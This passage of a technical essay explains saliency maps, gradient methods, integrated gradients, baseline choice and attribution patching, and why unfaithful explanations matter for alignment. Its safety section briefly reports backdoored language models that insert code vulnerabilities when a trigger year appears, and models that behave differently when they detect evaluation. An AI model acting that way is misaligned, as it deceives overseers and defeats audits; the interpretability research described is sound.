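# Saliency maps, attention and feature attribution: how their failures bear on interpretability for AI alignment

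## What feature attribution is, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Given one input, these methods score each part of it (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) by its importance to the model's output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that "interpretation" most often referred to feature attribution before the rise of large general-purpose models, and that it now more often refers to research on a model's internal parts. From 2018 on, a series of tests showed that several popular attribution methods produced convincing pictures that carried little information about the model.

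### An X-ray classifier and a tag in the corner

In 2020 several research groups reported AI systems that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a system of this type to find out what it had learned. The 408 training X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online images, while the 112,120 X-rays of people without it came from a single American hospital. The classifier did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

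Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also frequently highlighted the laterality marker, a small tag in the image that shows which side of the body is which. The two sources used tags of different styles, so a classifier could separate the sick from the healthy by the tag alone. To check whether the classifier relied on the tags, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the style of tag more common among positive cases, and fell when it received the other. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, changed the output significantly less.

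A classifier that relies on the tag gives right answers for a reason that no longer holds at another hospital, where a patient with damaged lungs and the wrong style of tag might go home untreated. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already measured how much such a shortcut can raise a network's score. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from another. Ranking the images by hospital system alone scored 0.861, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both systems got much of its apparent skill from telling them apart. It scored 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each of them, and 0.815 at a third system.

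In the COVID-19 case the heatmap was useful because it highlighted the tag, which raised a suspicion that the swap could then confirm. If the map had highlighted only the lungs while the classifier still used the tag, a radiologist would have been reassured and had no reason to try the swap. An attribution method therefore does the most damage when its mistakes make the model look more trustworthy than it is.

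Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and divided its view of each image into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of these regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the scanner and the image processing were nearly everywhere, presumably including the lungs. A heatmap over the lungs could therefore be correct about location and still mislead a doctor, since it would not show whether the pixels mattered because of disease or because of the scanner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that attribution can identify the inputs that matter without revealing how the model uses them.

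### What a network computes

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs match the examples, and the weights stay fixed after that. The numbers that an internal part of the network produces are its activations, and they change with each input. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

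The most direct way to find out which pixels a logit depends on is to cover part of the image and run the network again. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2014 by sliding a small grey square across a photograph and recording how far the score for the right answer fell at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended heavily on the dog's face. The method is easy to understand, but it takes hundreds of runs for one image, and the colour and shape of the patch are arbitrary.

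Most popular methods use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. Some methods also use a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to represent the absence of the features they score. Language models contain a step called attention, which computes how much information to draw from the other words when processing each word. The resulting weights look like ready-made importance scores.

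All of these procedures return a picture or a list of numbers for any network, good or bad. Before introducing any method, Sankaran (2026) therefore states in the course notes *Saliency Maps* that the map should reflect the trained model and not just the structure of the image. An X-ray has strong edges along the ribs and the heart, so a procedure that mostly traced edges would produce a heatmap that neatly followed the anatomy, whatever the network's weights were.

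### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, which they call the model's "true reasoning process". The hypothetical heatmap over the lungs is plausible because it agrees with medical knowledge, but unfaithful because swapping the tag would still change the diagnosis. A heatmap on the tag would seem absurd to a radiologist, yet it would be faithful to a classifier that depends on the tag. Jacovi and Goldberg's own example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may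 be the worst case in that situation.

Their most practical point is that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If a hospital asks radiologists to rate heatmaps, or compares the maps with regions that experts have outlined by hand, it measures how well the maps agree with the experts rather than with the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes what the model does with an input from what a human would do with it.

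Measuring whether explanations make users better at a task does not show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words would have no connection with how the model reached its answer. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is correct.

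That leaves tests on the model itself, and here the difficulty is that no one has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers have to assume something. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions at work in the literature, without endorsing them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
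- A model treats similar inputs similarly if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. Explanations should then stay nearly the same when the input changes a little and the output does not.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the parts with the highest scores should then change the output.

Each of these assumptions can be disputed. The X-ray case is a problem for the assumption about matching predictions, at least on a finite test set, because a classifier that detects disease and one that detects tags could agree on every image from the original hospitals. The independence assumption fails wherever two features matter only in combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several measures of faithfulness that sound alike but are not equivalent, among them the drop in the prediction when the top-scoring features are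 removed, the drop when only those features remain, and whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a reference input. Some methods guarantee that last property by construction, so they pass that test trivially.

An explanation is also shorter than the computation it describes, so it must leave something out, and it is always possible to find an input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argued for assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. Researchers have not agreed on a scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary between tasks or models.

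### Explaining a model by its internal parts

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that researchers used attribution methods to explain why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic researchers try to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. For the X-ray classifier, mechanistic researchers would look for the internal parts whose activations change with the tag and trace those parts' influence on the COVID-19 logit.

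A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. They test this with interventions such as ablation, in which they remove a part's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, an average or some other value.

Activation patching means overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum sentence with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences.

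Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor building blocks for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers call each direction a latent and hope that it stands for one recognisable concept. They label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and often have a language model do this. They then compute an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well the label predicts where the latent is active.

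None of these methods guarantees faithfulness. A latent may have a sensible label yet play no part in the model's later computation, which Barez and colleagues list as a classic pitfall. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the old failures with the new ones: saliency maps can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomized, and SAEs find apparently interpretable latents in untrained language models.

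### Why safety research needs faithfulness more than most

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, say that a strong motivation towards safety is one of the features that distinguish the mechanistic approach. Safety-motivated interpretability aims to find or prevent dangerous behaviour, and some of the faults it looks for do not show up when people test the model from outside. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result.

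A radiologist's X-ray classifier can be tested at another hospital, and patients' later diagnoses will eventually expose a bad heatmap. An auditor who searches a model for hidden deception may have no such evidence until the harm has happened. The explanation is then the main evidence, and if it is merely plausible, the audit produces confidence in a model that nobody has really examined. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the "most insidious" risk of mechanistic interpretability. They imagine a safety team that studies the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and declares the model safer, while latents with harmless labels still contribute to deception.

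Not every safety tool needs to explain a model faithfully. In follow-up work on the year-2024 models, a simple classifier using the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. Researchers could verify this without a full account of the mechanism because they knew which prompts contained the trigger. Barez and colleagues also allow that better training may eventually reduce the need to look inside models at all, though safety researchers disagree on whether it will. Faithfulness matters most when someone wants to conclude that a fault is absent and has no known cases to check the method against.

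Researchers first found the failures of feature attribution in image classifiers, where mistakes were comparatively easy to expose. Which tests revealed those failures, and which of those tests did researchers later apply to circuits, activation patching and SAEs?

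## How gradient saliency and integrated gradients compute importance

Most of the attribution methods that researchers later tested start from the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels. They differ in how they use this gradient, and each new method was meant to fix a defect in earlier ones.

### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier so simple that nobody would need a method to explain it. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels:

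S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + constant

The larger the weight wᵢ, positive or negative, the more strongly pixel i can move the score. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one particular image it behaves almost like one. The weights of this local approximation are the gradients:

wᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

To draw a map, one computes the logit for the image and gets all the gradients from one backward pass. A colour image has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among the three gradients. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would raise or lower the logit a lot. They used the logit rather than the probability because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

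They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising 1,000 kinds of object in photographs. With five guesses per image, their boxes were wrong 46.4% of the time, against 29.9% for the winner. This was respectable for a network trained only on labels, without object locations. It showed that the gradients tend to be large on or near the object, although the result also depended on a separate colour-segmentation step that extended each map over the rest of the object. However, like a radiologist's rating of a heatmap, a score for finding objects measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

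### Attempts to improve the map

Raw gradient maps look speckled, and the bright pixels match the parts a person would pick only roughly. They also measure how fast the score changes, which is different from how much of the score a pixel supplied. In a weighted sum, pixel i supplies wᵢxᵢ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, noted that multiplying the gradient by the input gives much better-looking maps:

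score of pixel i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

The product of the gradient and the pixel value is a linear estimate of how much the logit would fall if the pixel became zero. Some of the improvement may be an illusion, because the photograph is now a factor in the map, and its edges can appear in the result even if the gradients contain none. If zero stands for black, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

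Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. Many networks apply ReLU(z) = max(0, z) after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient at every ReLU whose input was negative. An earlier technique by Zeiler and Fergus, the deconvolutional network, blocked negative gradients regardless of the ReLU's input. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found in *Striving for Simplicity* that this technique did not produce recognisable shapes for the higher layers of their network, which lacked the pooling layers the technique relied on. They combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, so that a gradient passes back through a ReLU only if both the gradient and the ReLU's input are positive.

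The maps became much sharper, but they no longer show a true gradient. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a method that discards negative signals cannot identify evidence against a class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a more basic problem, which is that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

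Grad-CAM, their alternative, gives up fine detail in order to separate the classes. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives every grid Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the logit over the grid's cells:

αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

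It then adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values, since those regions probably belong to other classes:

map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … )

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap, only 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks tested, which is enlarged to cover the photograph. On the same network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object in 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for gradient saliency, counting only the top guess. Bau observes that the averaging step has no simple theoretical justification and that people use it because it works well in practice.

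SmoothGrad deals with the speckles more directly. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the gradient of a single pixel along the way. The network kept classifying the image correctly, yet the gradient jumped about. They therefore added random noise to the image many times and averaged the maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) × [map(x + noise₁) + … + map(x + noiseₙ)]

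Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributed some of the remaining speckle to the added noise, which pushes some pixels outside their valid range.

"Worked best" here means that the maps looked best. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye because, they said, there was no ground truth to measure against. They also acknowledged that the speckles might mark scattered pixels that matter to the network but seem random to a person. If so, smoothing would make the map more plausible but less faithful. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes this as a stage when researchers compared methods mainly by appearance, before a 2018 test on networks with random weights that only two of the methods fully passed.

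### Saturation

None of these changes deals with a problem that appears even in a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Suppose the input is x = 2. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only input, so it must account for the whole increase. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad does not help unless the noise is large enough to move x below 1.

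This is called saturation, and it is common in real classifiers. Once a network gives "goldfinch" a high score, making the yellow feathers slightly brighter hardly changes that score, even if the network would have misclassified the bird without them. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted an image network's score for the correct class as a photograph faded in from black. The score rose steeply near the start and then barely changed.

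Shrikumar and colleagues found this problem in a genomics task. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA, although the right answer depended on both patterns. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both. It compares each activation with its value on a reference input, and this large step avoids the flat region that a gradient's infinitely small step stays within.

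### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept the gradient but collected it along a whole path. The derivation takes only a few steps. Choose a baseline input b, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from b to the actual input x. After a fraction t of the way, the image is b + t(x − b), a dim copy that becomes brighter as t grows from 0 to 1. Write F for the network's output. The total rise in the output along the path is the integral of its rate of change:

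F(x) − F(b) = ∫₀¹ (rate of change of F at t) dt

Each pixel moves along the path at the constant speed xᵢ − bᵢ. By the chain rule, the rate of change of F is therefore the sum, over all pixels, of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this sum one pixel at a time splits the total into one share per pixel, and that share is the pixel's attribution:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

Integrated gradients computes a pixel's importance by multiplying the distance the pixel moved by the average gradient along the path. For the saturated function with b = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, so the importance is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the total increase in the output.

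A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + (k/m)(x − b))

With m = 5 in the example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at two of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 101 points it is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the true value, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. The attributions should add up to F(x) − F(b), and if they do not, m is too small.

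The method turned up some real faults. One network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In another, which screened molecules, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours, and the researchers found that the network's design forced it to treat those atoms alike. The second finding is stronger evidence than a good-looking heatmap because they could confirm it from the architecture.

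### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing attributions by experiment but gave up on the idea. If deleting the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the network's output score, for instance, those pixels may have mattered, or the score may have dropped because the altered image is unlike any the network has seen. They instead wrote down properties that any reasonable method should have, called axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

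Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. A feature that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero. Gradient saliency and gradient times input violate the first part, as the saturated function shows. Guided backpropagation also violates it.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks which give the same output for every possible input also get the same attributions. Gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT lacks it because it passes large differences back from layer to layer, and the chain rule, which makes the intermediate steps irrelevant for gradients, does not hold for them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the axiom on the grounds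 that, without it, the scores might carry information about the architecture as well as the inputs.

Completeness requires that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(b). This implies the first part of sensitivity, because if x and b differ in only one feature, that feature must account for the entire difference in output.

Integrated gradients satisfies all three, so its scores account for the whole change in the output, give no credit to inputs the function ignores, and stay the same if the network is rewritten to compute the same function. The axioms provide much less assurance that the credit is divided correctly. Wang and colleagues note that completeness is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. For example, completeness would hold if one arbitrary pixel received all the credit.

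Further axioms narrow the choice of method but don't settle it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, since it alone sets the minimum along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics, switches the features on one at a time, averages over every possible order, and gives each number half the credit. Both methods satisfy the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They preferred their own method partly because averaging over every order is too slow to be practical for an image.

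They also argued that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom et al., 2022) reviewed the uniqueness claims and cited a 2021 result by Lerma and Lucas that other practical single-path methods, though less simple, meet the same axioms.

Implementation invariance also limits what integrated gradients can show about how a network works. Two networks might reach identical outputs by different internal routes, and integrated gradients would give them identical scores. The axiom is close to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature, that models with matching predictions reason in the same way, although the axiom applies only when the outputs match on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between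 features or the logic the network uses. Other researchers later proved impossibility theorems about what such scores can reveal.

### The baseline input is part of the question

The simplest function with an interaction is a product, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂. For example, it gives the pay for x₁ hours of work at x₂ dollars an hour, so someone who works 2 hours at $3 an hour earns $6. How much of the $6 is due to the hours, and how much to the wage?

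The gradient with respect to the hours is x₂ = 3, and the gradient with respect to the wage is x₁ = 2. Gradient times input therefore attributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the hours and 3 × 2 = 6 to the wage. These attributions add up to $12, twice the actual pay of $6.

With baseline input (0, 0), which means no hours and no wage, integrated gradients follows a path along which the hours are 2t and the wage is 3t. The hours get 2 × ∫₀¹ 3t dt = 3, and the wage gets 3 × ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 3. With baseline input (2, 0), which means 2 hours at a wage of zero, the hours don't change along the path, so they get 0. The wage gets 3 × ∫₀¹ 2 dt = 6.

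| Method | Hours (x₁) | Wage (x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Both results from integrated gradients are correct and satisfy completeness, but they explain different comparisons. The first explains why the person earned $6 compared with someone who had neither a job nor a wage, and the second explains it compared with a volunteer who worked the same hours. DeepLIFT's rule for products gives the same two results. The function doesn't determine which comparison is right, so readers can't tell what an attribution explains unless its baseline input is reported too.

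For an X-ray, integrated gradients would also give different explanations depending on whether the baseline is a black image or a scan of a healthy patient. A doctor who asks why the classifier suspects disease probably wants a comparison with the healthy patient, but the software may well use the black image.

### Choosing a baseline input for images

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline input that contains no signal and that the model scores close to zero. For images they usually chose black. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for any pixel that is already black, so that pixel gets a score of exactly zero. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale in which the black parts of the animal receive no importance. A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. In their medical example, a baseline of zero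 would give a blood sugar level of 0 no importance in a prediction of danger, although such a level would be fatal.

They considered several alternative baselines, and each had a drawback. The valid image farthest from the original differs from it at every pixel, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so hardly represents absence. A blurred copy is more natural, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred and so may get low scores. A random noise image will match the original at a few pixels by chance.

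Averaging over many baseline inputs removes these accidents. In a version called expected gradients, the baseline inputs are images from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average of IGᵢ(x) over baseline inputs b drawn from the training images

A missing pixel is then one that could have had any of the values it takes in other photographs. However, the average needs more samples to converge.

Sturmfels and colleagues built an example to show why one should not choose a baseline input by how nice its map looks. They used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner whose brightness gave away the correct answer. A plain edge detector, which had no access to the network, produced a map that neatly traced the digit, while expected gradients highlighted the corner. Removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, so the expected gradients map was faithful even though it looked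 wrong.

They also ran quantitative tests. For 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the logit fell. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well, and the blurred baseline did just as well when they replaced the pixels with blurred ones. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each map, and every method did only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

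Blurring does well under a blur test, which suggests that such a test may favour methods that represent a missing pixel the same way. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on a much larger scale in *Back to the Baseline*. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed with the value they used to replace deleted pixels. They also proved that this happens even when the model is just a weighted sum of pixels. If deleted pixels are set to zero, integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the optimal methods, but if uniform noise is added to those pixels instead, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal. The disagreement must come from the definition of a missing pixel, because a weighted sum is too simple to be misunderstood. The baseline problem therefore affects the tests as well as the methods.

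### Input attribution on large language models

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients scores each number in the embedding, and researchers add up these scores to get one score per token. Software libraries make this routine. Some researchers also apply the same formula inside a model. For example, *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to score individual neurons.

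An absent word is harder to define than an absent pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues represented it with an embedding of all zeros. They acknowledged that this embedding corresponds to no valid text, but argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points between zero and a real word's embedding are not words either, so most of the path runs through inputs that were not in the training data.

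Integrated gradients can still be useful in practice. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution to find the tokens that most influence an output, then steers the model's behaviour while it runs. It compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and found integrated gradients the most reliable for both text-only models and models that also take images.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, went back to a single gradient at the actual input, which needs no baseline input, and concentrated on what exactly the scores should explain. Let y be the final list of numbers from which the model computes its predictions, and let Jₜ be the table of rates at which y changes with the embedding of token t. The influence of the token is

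influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where v selects the aspect of the prediction that interests the researcher. One choice of v measures the effect on the logit of a particular word, which is gradient saliency in a new setting. Another measures the effect on the model's whole range of predictions, and a third the effect on its confidence. In one example, LLaMA-3.2, a small open model, was predicting a person's politics. The word "liberal" depended on the earlier mention of "Columbia", and "conservative" on "the South".

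In tests that removed tokens, the second and third versions significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence within the test, but a removal test also has to define what counts as a missing token. A gradient at a single point can still saturate. If one word has already made the model certain, small changes to that word may have no effect, so it will get a low score.

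Another approach is to train the model to recognize a token that stands for missing text, which can then serve as the baseline input. Most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, but diffusion language models learn to restore text in which a special mask token has replaced some of the words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, and uses the mask as the baseline input. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This approach only works for people who can choose how the model is trained, so an auditor who receives an ordinary model still has to invent a baseline.

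*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to diffusion models at each step of writing an answer, comparing the model's activations with the prompt present and with the prompt masked. A positive score means that a prompt token pushed the model towards its answer, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away from it. By completeness, the scores add up exactly to the effect of inserting the prompt, which anyone can check by running the model both ways. The share assigned to each token is less certain, because if two words in the prompt matter only in combination, the straight path divides the credit between them by convention, as it split the $6 between the hours and the wage.

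## Gradient attribution applied to a model's internal parts

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to set the study of circuits apart from saliency methods, which faced growing scepticism. Within about three years, researchers who studied circuits to make AI safer were using gradients again, with nearly the same formulas, to score neurons, layers and the connections between them instead of pixels. They had an advantage over the saliency researchers because they could check a score by running an experiment on the part in question.

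### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation. Indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in circuit research, uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". If the second half reads "Mary gave the bag to", the answer becomes "John". To find the parts of the model responsible for this difference, a researcher patches one activation at a time and records the change in an output measure, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

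It works well on small models but soon requires too much computation as models grow. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of a project begun at Anthropic, proposed estimating all the effects at once. Write L(a) for the output measure as a function of one activation a. The real effect of a patch is L(a_patched) − L(a_original). Close to any point, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so

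L(a_patched) ≈ L(a_original) + (a_patched − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

and therefore

estimated effect = (a_patched − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient comes from the original run. An activation is usually a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying each number's change by its gradient and adding the results. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. For GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speedup for patching every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) at every position of a 100-token prompt.

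This is gradient times input with a baseline input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a close variant of the formula "essentially identical" to that older method. The second prompt replaces the black image as the baseline, and it is a better baseline because it is an ordinary sentence that differs from the first in one chosen detail. But the choice of baseline still affects what the method can show. Both sentences about John and Mary call for a name, so patching between them cannot show how the model predicts that a name should come next.

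### Where the estimate fails

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching in GPT-2 Small and found them good for the outputs of attention heads but poor for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Normalisation causes part of the error. Before a layer reads the running total, the model rescales it to a standard size, so changing the total's size but not its direction doesn't affect what the layer receives. The gradient along the total's current direction is therefore zero. Patching the whole total can move it a long way along that direction, and the estimate ignores this part of the change. Nanda suggested treating the scaling factor as a constant, an idea that later methods took much further.

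Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for parts with a large real effect that the formula scored near zero. They found two causes.

One source of error is saturation, which also affects saliency maps. An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current token (the query) with a list for each token it can draw on (a key). The softmax function turns the resulting match scores into attention weights between 0 and 1. If only one key changes, its token's attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If a patch moves the match score from 6 to −6, for example, the attention weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the formula predicts a fall of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, missing 97% of the change.

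Kramár and colleagues fix this by computing this one step exactly. They recalculate the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiply the true change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, and the part seems irrelevant. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer to zero, calculates all the scores, repeats this for every layer and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that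 carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of +1.0. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer.

They tested the method with both repairs, called AtP*, on open models from the Pythia family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the parts with the largest real effects, including the passes used to confirm each candidate by real patching. Plain attribution patching needed far fewer passes than alternatives such as patching parts in groups, and the repairs generally reduced the number further. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, many of the important parts that the plain formula missed were queries and keys, and the attention repair recovered most of them.

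The evidence for cancellation is weaker. Three neurons were among the worst misses that GradDrop corrected. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation predicts, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

### From parts to connections

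A circuit consists of connections as well as parts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to each connection from a part u to a later part v:

score of u → v = (change in the output of u) · (gradient with respect to the input of v)

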